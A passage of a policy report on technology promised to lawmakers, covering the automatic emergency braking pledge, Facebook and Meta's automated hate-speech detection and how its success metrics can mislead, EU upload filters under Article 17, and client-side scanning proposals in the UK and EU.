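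On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". When NHTSA announced the standard in 2024, it expected many vehicles to comply ahead of the deadline, and it reported that many from model years 2019 and 2020 could repeatedly avoid both cars and pedestrian dummies at speeds above those in its existing tests. The two findings are compatible because the standard applies to every vehicle, including those with the weakest systems.

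Despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, the extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline still applies. The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the decision especially confusing because the government is hurrying to put driverless cars on the road, and those also rely on automatic braking.

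### Why the companies kept the pledge

The pledge was easier to keep because AEB was already on sale. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had it on nearly all their vehicles in the first year of reporting, so Ford and Porsche were adopting a proven technology, whereas the Pentagon had promised a dud rate that its engineers did not know how to achieve. But availability alone does not usually make a safety feature universal. NHTSA's ratings programme also promoted electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, and technology for seeing behind the car, but only about 70 per cent of vehicles had either while the agency relied on ratings.

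The pledge may also have been kept because NHTSA and IIHS published each company's progress, so the industry average could not conceal a company that fell behind. Companies did more of what the published tally measured than of what it left out. About 90 per cent of light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, but only about 65 per cent of that model year's vehicles met the more demanding braking tests in NHTSA's ratings. Similarly, General Motors equipped nearly all of its lighter vehicles long before most of its heavier ones, which had a later deadline and no target of their own.

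The timing suggests that publicity alone was not enough. Porsche was last in the first report, with 0 per cent, and had reached only 70 per cent five years later. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were all between 70 and 75 per cent in 2022 and between 96 and 99 per cent a year later. The deadline probably mattered more to them than years of poor published figures. By then Congress had also ordered a binding rule, so they would soon have had to fit AEB anyway. It is hard to say how much the public count contributed, because there is no similar pledge with private results to compare it with.

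### Whether the pledge delayed a stronger rule

Critics said in 2017 that NHTSA was neglecting its duty by letting carmakers decide for themselves, which left no federal minimum, according to the news report *NHTSA No Need to Mandate Automatic Emergency Braking*. Later events support them on one point. NHTSA had said it would write a rule if monitoring showed a need, but it wrote one only after Congress ordered it to. The 2029 deadline falls about eight years after that order. If NHTSA had started in January 2017 and taken as long, a binding standard would have applied from about the end of 2024.

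The argument for the pledge is that it put AEB in cars sooner than a rule would have, and the record for heavy trucks supports this. NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to work on an AEB rule for heavy trucks but did not propose one until June 2023. If the rule for cars had taken that long, millions of people would have bought cars without AEB. A rule written in 2017 would probably also have been weaker than the one NHTSA issued in 2024, because the technology was less mature and the petitioners had not specifically asked for pedestrian braking.

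NHTSA could have worked on a stricter standard for later in the decade while the companies fitted basic systems by 2022 under the pledge. Its best reason for not doing both was its limited staff and long list of other rules. Yet once Congress ordered a rule for cars, the agency took 19 months to propose one and two and a half years in all to finish it, which suggests that much of the expected delay came from its priorities.

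## Content moderation: automated detection promised to legislators

A social network's detection of hate speech is harder to verify than the carmakers' braking pledge, because missed posts are harder to count than cars. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told two US Senate committees that artificial intelligence would help to find hate speech. He hoped that within "a five-to-10-year period" Facebook would have software that could grasp some of the nuances of hateful language and flag posts more accurately, Quartz reported. He said the technology was not yet ready, and his forecast put its arrival between April 2023 and April 2028.

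### What the senators had asked

The senators had called Zuckerberg in over the misuse of Facebook users' data, but several also asked about harmful posts. John Cornyn asked whether Facebook bore some responsibility for what appeared on it, and Zuckerberg agreed that it did. He said that Facebook would in future filter posts with AI instead of relying on users to report them, according to The Texas Tribune (2018). Society would then have to decide "when we want to require companies to take action proactively". Ben Sasse worried that Facebook might suppress debate about abortion. Zuckerberg told him that the shift to AI would raise "massive questions for society" about companies' obligations, Townhall (2018) reported.

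Both answers tied the question of legal duties to technology that Facebook did not yet have. A senator could easily have concluded from them that it was too early to legislate, though Zuckerberg did not ask Congress to wait.

Zuckerberg's one working example was terrorist propaganda. Of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed, its software already flagged nearly all before anyone saw it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Such propaganda is easier to detect than hate speech, partly because much of it consists of copies of known videos. For hate speech, Zuckerberg offered human reviewers in the meantime, and said Facebook would have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. He conceded that there would be "a higher error rate than I'm happy with" until the work was more automated, according to Inverse.

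The forecast was an aspiration, with a range of dates but no error rate, list of languages or test, and Facebook would face no penalty if it proved wrong.

Congress has not required platforms to look for hate speech, but any link between this and Zuckerberg's forecast is a weak inference. The US constitution protects most hate speech, so courts would probably have struck down a law requiring companies to remove it. Some senators were more worried about Facebook removing too much than too little. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018), in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan*, noted that lawmakers questioned Zuckerberg for more than ten hours that week and mostly agreed that the status quo had failed, but lacked concrete proposals for changing it. The forecast may have made inaction easier to defend, but no bill was close to passing.

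### How a moderation classifier works

A classifier is software that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. To build one, people label many old posts as violating or acceptable, and a program learns which patterns of words and images go with each label. The classifier then scores every new post from 0 to 1, and the company chooses what to do at each level. For example, it might delete posts that score above 0.95, and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer or show them to fewer people.

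Lowering the threshold for deletion catches more hate speech but also removes more innocent posts. People who describe abuse they have suffered often repeat the abuser's words, so the classifier can give their posts high scores too. A better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, but with any given classifier, the company can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

This type of classifier also needs examples in each language. Facebook had no bank of hateful terms to build automated filters from in Afghanistan, and it had not translated its hate speech pages into Dari or Pashto, the country's two main languages, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

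### Three ways to measure success

Companies and their critics have used three measures of how well automated detection works. The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. The removal share (this section's term) is the share of hate speech views that went to posts the company removed. Prevalence is the share of all post views that went to hate speech.

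Suppose users of a small network view posts 2 billion times in a month. The network carries 10,000 hateful posts, and each gets 100 views, for a total of 1 million. The company removes 500 of these posts after people have seen them. Its software found 485 of them, and users reported the other 15.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 485 of 500 removed posts | 97% |
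| Removal share | 50,000 of 1 million hateful views | 5% |
| Prevalence | 1 million of 2 billion views | 0.05% |

The company could truthfully announce that its software finds 97 per cent of the hate speech the company removes, although 95 per cent of the hateful posts are still up. If the company stopped reading user reports, it would remove 15 fewer posts, and its proactive rate, the share of removed posts found by software, would rise to 100 per cent.

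Prevalence is harder to manipulate, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. If total viewing doubled while views of hate speech stayed the same, prevalence would halve. It would also fall by almost half if the company showed the 9,500 remaining posts to half as many people. Users would then be better off, though the company would have removed no additional posts. None of the three measures covers end-to-end encrypted messages, which the company cannot read.

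### The leaked estimates of 2021

Facebook had improved very quickly as measured by its proactive rate, the share of the hate speech it removed that its software had found. AdExchanger reported that the rate was 24 per cent when Facebook began publishing it, 88.8 per cent in early 2020 and 95 per cent a quarter later. By October 2021 it was over 97 per cent.

That month The Wall Street Journal published estimates from leaked internal documents, and Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reproduced some of the estimates. In mid-2019 a senior engineer had estimated the removal share for Facebook's automated systems at 2 per cent. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. He wrote that the company did not have, "and possibly never will have", a model that caught even a majority of such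 harms in sensitive areas. In March 2021 another team estimated the share at 3 to 5 per cent for hate speech and 0.6 per cent for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

The documents also showed that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes inflated the proactive rate, much as ignoring user reports would in the example above.

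In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He said the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05 per cent of views. He argued that it was wrong to look only at removals, because Facebook also showed doubtful posts to fewer people and stopped recommending groups that often broke the rules. He acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but gave no competing estimate of the share of hate speech Facebook removed.

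Both sides' figures could be correct, as the worked example shows. Rosen had a good case that prevalence is closer to what users experience, but even a low prevalence can mean a great deal of hate speech on a network of Facebook's size. A year earlier the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, had calculated from Facebook's figures that users might see hate speech as many as 10 billion times a week (Fortune, 2020). Prevalence is also an average, so it doesn't show who sees the hate speech. Members of a targeted minority may see far more than others, and Facebook itself warned against drawing conclusions about the average user from the figure.

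The removal share is more useful for judging Zuckerberg's forecast, since he had told senators that software would recognise hate speech. Three years later, the software led to the removal of very little hate speech. Rosen attributed a significant part of the fall in prevalence to better AI, but he did not separate this from the effect of changes to the News Feed, which his *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* also credited.

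### Article 17: a filter that must spare parody

EU legislators imposed a duty to detect before the software could do everything the law required. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube directly liable when users upload protected works illegally. A platform can escape liability if, among other things, it monitors uploads for works that rights holders want kept off (SCL, *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17*, 2022). "Upload filters" were a major point of dispute in negotiations over the directive (Verfassungsblog, *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, 2022). The final text does not mention them, but a large platform had no other practical way to comply.

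The directive also protects users. Platforms need only make "best efforts" to block infringing works, but those efforts must not result in lawful works being blocked, and users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

Copyright filters mostly work by matching uploads against recordings that rights holders supply. The software reduces each recording to a compact "fingerprint" of its sound or images, does the same to each upload, and looks for overlaps. This works well for finding a copied song, even a slightly altered one. But a film review that includes a clip also matches, and so may a parody that sets new words to the original music. The filter can measure how many seconds overlap, but whether the use is lawful depends on its purpose and context, which a fingerprint does not contain.

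The European Commission issued guidance in June 2021, three days before member states had to put the directive into national law. It accepted that no existing technology could judge, to the standard the law required, whether an upload was infringing. Platforms should therefore in principle automatically block only what was "manifestly infringing", and let other uploads appear while any dispute was settled. The Commission then weakened this rule by letting rights holders earmark works, such as a newly released film, whose unauthorised sharing could cause them significant harm. Platforms were to take extra care with these works, which could include having a person check an upload before it appeared.

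Germany's 2021 law gave platforms a rule that software can apply. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and takes only a small amount, such as 15 seconds of film or music. Users can also flag a longer extract as lawful. The 15-second limit is a crude way to identify parody.

Poland had meanwhile asked the Court of Justice to strike down the preventive duties or, if they could not be separated from the rest, the whole of Article 17 (Quintais, 2022, *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key*). The Court rejected the challenge on 26 April 2022. It agreed that the duties limited freedom of expression and, according to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), saw no valid alternative to automatic filtering at the time. But it held in *Poland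 v European Parliament and Council* (2022) that the directive contained enough safeguards to make the limit lawful. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, and platforms could not be required to block material if they would have to judge for themselves whether it was illegal.

This is unusually strong evidence of reliance, because the Court gave the safeguards as its reason for upholding the law. The Court also dealt sensibly with the limits of the technology. Platforms have no duty to block an upload when software cannot tell whether it is lawful, so the law does not depend on better filters being developed. Compliance is hard to check, however, because the Court set no error rate for "adequately" and, as the law firm Wiggin noted, left member states to strike a fair balance in their own laws. Platforms risk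 lawsuits from film studios if they block too little, but mostly risk complaints from individual users if they block too much. Users can demand that a person review the decision, but a topical post, such as a joke about a recent match, may have lost its value by the time the review ends.

### Meta's retreat in January 2025

Zuckerberg also gave wrongful removals as his reason when he announced in January 2025 that Meta, formerly Facebook, would use less automation. Filters would stop looking for every kind of violation and focus on illegal and "high-severity" content. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report a post, although Zuckerberg had told senators seven years earlier that Facebook would stop depending on users' reports. Meta would also require more confidence before removing anything. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff", he said, according to a transcript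 by Tech Policy Press, but Meta would also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

Under the old system, Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, but it was also removing far less. It acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook that quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A year earlier it had acted on 7.4 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A company that halves its removals will roughly halve its mistakes even if its software is no more accurate. The removal figures are not specific to the United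 States, so they cannot show how much of the drop in mistakes came from removing less.

Meta said prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation, with small rises for bullying and violent content. One explanation is that most of the posts it stopped removing broke no rules or were seen by few people. That would fit the leaked estimates, since removals that account for only a few per cent of hateful views cannot affect prevalence much. But Meta had loosened its hate speech rules in January, dropping some restrictions on how users could discuss immigration and gender. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count towards prevalence, so the figures before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

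### Language models take over

Meta was by then testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as moderators. It trained them on its written rules and reported in spring 2025 that they were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. Such models have learned from a vast range of text, so they need far fewer labelled examples than older classifiers and handle slang and context better. Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its new systems covered the languages of 98 per cent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. It promised to let the models take over enforcement only where they had consistently outperformed its existing methods in all its tests.

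That is a sensible acceptance test in outline, but Meta sets the benchmarks, runs the tests and decides what to publish. The early results it released were impressive but included none for hate speech. The models caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of accounts impersonating celebrities by 80 per cent.

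Meta has moved quickly from human reviewers to AI. Language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review by June 2026, and the company planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta says that its models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 per cent more violations, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports. These figures are relative, so if human reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong. They are also averages, so the models could do worse than people on hate speech while doing much better on scams.

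Some Meta employees think this is happening with difficult posts. They told The Guardian in November that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said some teams had shrunk by half. The employees may have been worried about their jobs, and anecdotes cannot establish an error rate. But their complaints match a warning from the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, wrote that AI still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

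Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, has the newest overall figures. About 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct, a measure Meta calls precision. Meta first published this measure for the third quarter of 2025, when it was over 90 per cent on Facebook and over 87 per cent on Instagram (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). Meta credits language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent in two quarters. Violent content became more common, which Meta attributed to world events. It reported no notable change for hate speech.

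Precision is a useful addition, because the older measures did not count the innocent posts that Meta removed. But it combines the work of people and software across many rules. It also doesn't count the violations Meta misses, so a company can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

Prevalence may also become less reliable as a check. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI to help measure it. If similar models both remove hate speech and estimate how much is left, a coded insult that one fails to recognise may also get past the other, making prevalence look lower than it is. Regular checks by human reviewers who had not seen the models' answers would reduce this risk.

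### Has the forecast come true?

Taken literally, Zuckerberg's forecast has probably come true within the ten years he gave. He predicted tools that could handle "some of" the nuances and flag posts more accurately than those of 2018, and today's language models can do that. Almost any improvement would have fulfilled his forecast.

Senators could reasonably have expected that software would find most hate speech and that Facebook would no longer need users to report it. Meta has not shown that its software finds most hate speech, and since January 2025 its policy has been to rely on user reports for less serious violations. No American law required Meta to use its detection software, even as the software improved.

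The missing figure is the current share of hate speech that Meta removes in each language. Meta could estimate it by having people label a random sample of the posts that users viewed, then checking how many of the hateful ones its systems later removed. Its employees made such estimates in 2019 and 2021, but the public learned of them only through a leak.

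## Scanning encrypted messages: legal powers written for tools that did not exist

Meta can run detection software on public posts, but its computers cannot read WhatsApp messages because they are end-to-end encrypted. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the phones in the conversation can unscramble it. WhatsApp has 42 million users in the UK, according to Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025). Encryption protects them from criminals, governments and the company itself, but it also prevents the company from noticing when someone sends images of child sexual abuse.

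Client-side scanning is one proposed way to detect illegal pictures in encrypted messages. Software on the sender's phone checks a picture before the app encrypts it, and blocks or reports it if it looks illegal. British and European officials promised that technology could find abuse images without weakening privacy for everyone else. The UK passed a law that could make companies use such technology, and the European Commission proposed one, before anyone had shown that a tool could do this.

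People use encrypted apps so that only the recipient can see what they send. Client-side scanning, which runs on the phone, leaves the encryption intact, as its supporters say, because the message still travels scrambled. But somebody else may see a picture whenever the software flags it, so users' privacy depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

### A billion images a day

Suppose a messaging service carries a billion images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier detects 90 per cent of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. Each day it would flag 900 illegal images and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

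This happens because illegal images are so rare. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would still leave 100,000 false alarms a day. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the true share on an encrypted service. If it were one in 10,000, the classifier would correctly flag 90,000 images a day, but at the original false alarm rate 92 per cent of its flags would still be wrong.

A second check can help enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes:

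| Method | Illegal images found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Two classifiers with unrelated errors | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Two classifiers, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 810 | 500,000 | 0.16% |
| Matching against known images | 450 | 30 | 94% |

The second row is optimistic, because two classifiers will often misclassify the same holiday photo. People could make the second check instead. At ten seconds an image, about 350 reviewers working eight-hour days could check a million images a day, which a large company could afford. But strangers would then see a million innocent private pictures daily. Many would be family photos of children in the bath or intimate photos of young-looking adults, since the software is most likely to misclassify those.

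Matching avoids most of this by looking only for images that investigators have already identified. The software computes a short code for each picture, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known images. An exact hash almost never produces a false match, but changing a single pixel defeats it. A perceptual hash usually still matches after an image is cropped or compressed, though it occasionally produces false matches.

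The last row of the table is based on three assumptions: half of the illegal images are already known, matching finds 90 per cent of those, and it wrongly matches 3 innocent images in 100 million. Matching misses all 500 new images, some of which may show a child who is still being abused.

### Apple's matching system

The rate of 3 in 100 million is one that Apple reported for its own software. In August 2021 the company announced a matching system for photos that American users were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The system did not cover messages, but it would have run on the phone, as a message scanner would. It was to work as follows:

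1. Child-protection organisations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple uses only those that organisations in at least two jurisdictions have supplied.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its perceptual hash with a program called NeuralHash.
3. The phone compares the hash with an encrypted copy of the list, in such a way that the phone itself cannot learn the result. It attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo.
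4. Each matching voucher holds a fragment of a key. Apple can rebuild the key, and open the matching vouchers, only once an account has about 30 matches.
5. Apple checks those photos with a second, different hash. A reviewer then looks at low-resolution copies and, if they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it.

The threshold in step 4 does most to prevent false accusations. If one in a million photos falsely matched, a far worse rate than in Apple's test, a user with a million photos should expect one false match. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is about e⁻¹/30!, or roughly 1 in 10³³. Apple promised only that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year.

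Errors are not always independent, though. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical photos of the same scene could get 40 false matches. People can also cause errors on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same hash. In principle, an attacker could use such images to incriminate somebody. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that the second hash would catch such false matches.

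The main objection was that a phone scanning for abuse images could just as easily scan for a banned cartoon or a photo of a protest, and its owner could not tell from the list of hashes what it was looking for. Fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, set out this and other dangers that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Apple had no technical answer to the objection, but said it would refuse any government that asked it to add other material. Requiring two organisations to supply each hash made secret additions harder, but a government could still pass a law requiring Apple to add material.

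Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and "quietly shelved" it in 2022 (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The company later explained that scanning private data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to demands for wider searches. Its engineers had specified the safeguard against false accusations more precisely than most promised safeguards are, but outsiders never tested the complete system. Better matching would not have removed the risks Apple cited.

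### Five British prototypes

The British government launched its Safety Tech Challenge Fund in September 2021, a month after Apple's announcement. Its press release, *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse*, announced five winning projects in the £555,000 competition, which were to develop technology that could detect abuse images "without breaking end-to-end encryption". Computer Weekly reported that one team planned to scan for these images on users' devices before encryption, which its members claimed was the best way to protect privacy.

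The teams had five months to build their tools. The government asked REPHRAIN, a publicly funded British research centre on online harms, to evaluate the results independently. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, describes the nine groups of criteria they drew up, which cover matters such as human rights, security, accuracy and whether users could challenge a decision. They published a draft of the criteria on 24 March 2022, the month the team in Computer Weekly's report was due to finish, and a final version in July. The developers therefore built their tools before they knew how REPHRAIN would judge them.

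Anderson summarised the five prototypes in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs still considered harmful*:

- One matched pictures and videos against known abuse material. Its developers were the only team with access to such material for training or testing.
- One was an encrypted messaging tool with a profanity filter and an image scanner, linked to age verification.
- Three detected nudity, with various ways of checking ages and of reporting to parents or the service provider.

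Anderson concluded that none came close to reasonable standards of effectiveness and privacy. He had argued against scanning for years, so his criticism was predictable, but the evaluators reached a similar conclusion. REPHRAIN found that a service cannot guarantee confidentiality if software monitors everything users intend to send privately. In a press statement, the centre said the technology was "not fit as a solution" and urged Parliament to consider the evidence before voting.

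The evaluation is better evidence about design than about accuracy. REPHRAIN worked from project descriptions, progress reports and meetings with the developers, and recorded which protections were present or missing. It did not produce error rates that a regulator could compare with the example above. Four of the five teams had no real abuse images, so they could not have measured their detection rates on them.

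A company called Cyacomb developed the matching prototype with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The IWF tested it in a closed environment that simulated a private messaging app. It said that scanning inside an encrypted system was impossible, but that software could stop known images before they entered it. The charity thought the tool had potential if combined with other measures. This is the fund's most encouraging result, and it is consistent with the fact that matching produces few false alarms. But Anderson thought the prototype had inadequate controls against false accusations and against someone extending the search to other material, and Apple had been unable to answer the latter objection.

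British officials also knew the work was unfinished. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agencies, surveyed possible techniques in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They were more hopeful than Anderson, but said that some techniques needed further research and that nobody yet had a framework for evaluating them consistently.

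### "Technically feasible"

Parliament was meanwhile debating the Online Safety Bill, which became law in October 2023. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, issue two kinds of "technology notice" to deal with abuse material in private messages (Ofcom, 2026). One orders a company to use "accredited technology", a tool that Ofcom or its appointee has certified against minimum standards of accuracy. The other orders a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool that would meet those standards.

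WhatsApp, Signal and other services warned that they might have to leave the UK if the law made them weaken encryption. Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill* reports that the government first added a safeguard requiring Ofcom to obtain a report from a "skilled person" before issuing a notice. Then, on 6 September 2023, at the bill's last main stage in the House of Lords, the minister Lord Parkinson said that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and where the tool had accreditation, according to the transcript in Pixel Envy's *U.K. Government Says It Will Not Require Tech Companies to Use Impossible*. He said that if no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could not require its use.

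The Financial Times called this a concession, while the government told the BBC that its position had not changed. The bill already required accreditation, which supported the government's account. But Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, asked where the clause mentioned technical feasibility. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), a copy of the official record, shows that Parkinson cited no such wording. He replied that a tool had to meet standards of accuracy and "must have privacy safeguards in place", and that Ofcom could not require a tool that failed these tests. Later in the debate, Moylan said everybody knew that Ofcom could not use the power without breaching encryption.

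At least one peer relied on the statement. A member of the committee that had examined the draft bill said he "took comfort" from it (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The statement is unlikely to have got the bill passed, since the bill had wide support and was almost finished. It may have mattered more to the messaging companies, which stayed.

The government had promised to find abuse images without weakening privacy, but accreditation under the Act measures only accuracy. Ofcom must separately consider privacy and free expression before ordering a company to use a particular tool, and it must also comply with human rights law. These duties constrain Ofcom, but they call for judgement and set no fixed standard for a tool to meet. A tool that scanned every picture on every phone could be accredited if it was accurate, leaving Ofcom to decide afterwards whether the scanning was proportionate.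 The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) argues that client-side scanning should fail at the earlier stage, because a technology should be found technically feasible only if it is also safe.

### What Ofcom has accredited

By mid-November 2026, more than three years after the Act became law, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools. In February it had told Parliament that this part of the Act was still "not active". Ofcom first had to consult and advise the government on accuracy standards, which the government then had to approve. The consultation drew more than 800 responses, 782 of them from a campaign supporting encryption. Ofcom gave its advice in May 2026, and the UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

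Ofcom's draft of the standards, *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), sets a pass mark for evidence but no maximum error rate. A developer answers questions about the tool, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The tool needs at least 80 per cent of the points on its performance metrics, which include the false alarm rate, and at least 60 per cent on each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. If there were five questions on the metrics, a tool could reach 80 per cent with full marks on four and zero on the fifth.

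Developers must report the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent items that the tool wrongly flags, and show that the tool suits the setting it was designed for. A rate that would be disastrous on WhatsApp might be tolerable on a small public forum, which is a reason not to set one maximum rate for every tool. But without a maximum, much depends on the assessor's judgment. According to Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses*, the National Crime Agency wanted the test data to have an explicit ratio of innocent to illegal content. Such a ratio would reveal the problem in the billion-image example.

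The developer may also be the only one to test the tool. Ofcom considered requiring independent performance tests but decided against it, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The consultancy PUBLIC had estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that the scheme would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million to set up with independent tests, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for an audit of documents alone. Tests would also need a secure collection of illegal images, which few organisations may lawfully handle.

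PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up and each accreditation to take another 4 to 9 months. If setup began when the government published the standards, the first accredited tool would arrive between July 2027 and August 2028. Ofcom would then need a skilled person's report on the company concerned, and would have to warn the company and give it a chance to respond.

Ofcom could issue a best-endeavours notice sooner, because that needs published standards but no accredited tool. No such notice appears to have been publicly reported. Parkinson's assurance does not rule one out, since he told peers that Ofcom should be able to make companies use their "considerable resources" to develop a solution.

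On 16 November Ofcom finalised other rules under the Act and left out client-side scanning. It said it had no power "to regulate devices", though Martin reports that it did not rule out using a technology notice to require scanning in future. The new rules would require large platforms to look for previously unknown abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. In encrypted chats, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that the police have reported. This requires no scanning of private pictures, though Ofcom acknowledged it could still interfere significantly with privacy. If Parliament approves, the rules will take effect in February 2027.

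### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed a broader power in May 2022. A court or independent authority could order a service to look for known abuse images, new ones, and attempts by adults to groom children, including in encrypted messages. Companies could choose the technology, but it had to be effective, reliable and as unintrusive as possible.

Its impact assessment gave high accuracy figures, largely from people who had developed the tools. For known images, it cited a false match rate of at most one in 50 billion for Microsoft's PhotoDNA, from testimony by Hany Farid, who helped create the tool. For new images, it cited a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that supplies detection software. When Thorn set the classifier so that 99.9 per cent of the images it flagged were illegal, it found 80 per cent of the illegal images in the test data. For grooming,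 Microsoft had reported that its tool was 88 per cent accurate, a figure that does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms.

The PhotoDNA figure, if correct, would mean one false match every 50 days on a service with a billion images a day. Even if Thorn's figure is correct, legislators can learn almost nothing from it about a messaging app, because it depends on how many of the test images were illegal. If half were, finding 80 per cent of the illegal images while being right 99.9 per cent of the time would imply a false alarm rate of about 0.08 per cent. On the billion-image service, if 1,000 of the day's images were illegal, the same classifier would find 800 of them and wrongly flag about 800,000 innocent ones. Only 0.1 per cent of its flags would be correct, compared with 99.9 per cent in the test.

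The proposal lost its compulsory scanning of encrypted messages over the next three and a half years:

| Date | Text | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Commission's proposal | Authorities could order scanning |
| November 2023 | European Parliament's position | Exempt from scanning orders |
| June 2024 | Belgian compromise | Users would consent to scanning or lose the ability to send pictures and links |
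| Mid-2025 | Danish compromise | Authorities could order scanning |
| November 2025 | Position of the member states | No compulsory scanning; companies may scan voluntarily |

The Belgian text never reached a vote because too few governments supported it, and Denmark dropped compulsory scanning after Germany came out against it. In their text, the member states still ask the Commission to reassess whether compulsory detection is necessary and feasible, so it could return if the technology improves.

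Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a final law. Until they did, companies that voluntarily scanned unencrypted messages depended on a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, due to expire in April 2026. In *Separating fact from fiction on the technology*, the IWF complains of "the absence of a clear legal framework" for voluntary detection and urges policymakers to agree on the new law. By then, the dispute over a tool that did not exist had delayed the whole law, including the parts covering tools companies had used for years.

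### Whether a legal power would produce the tool

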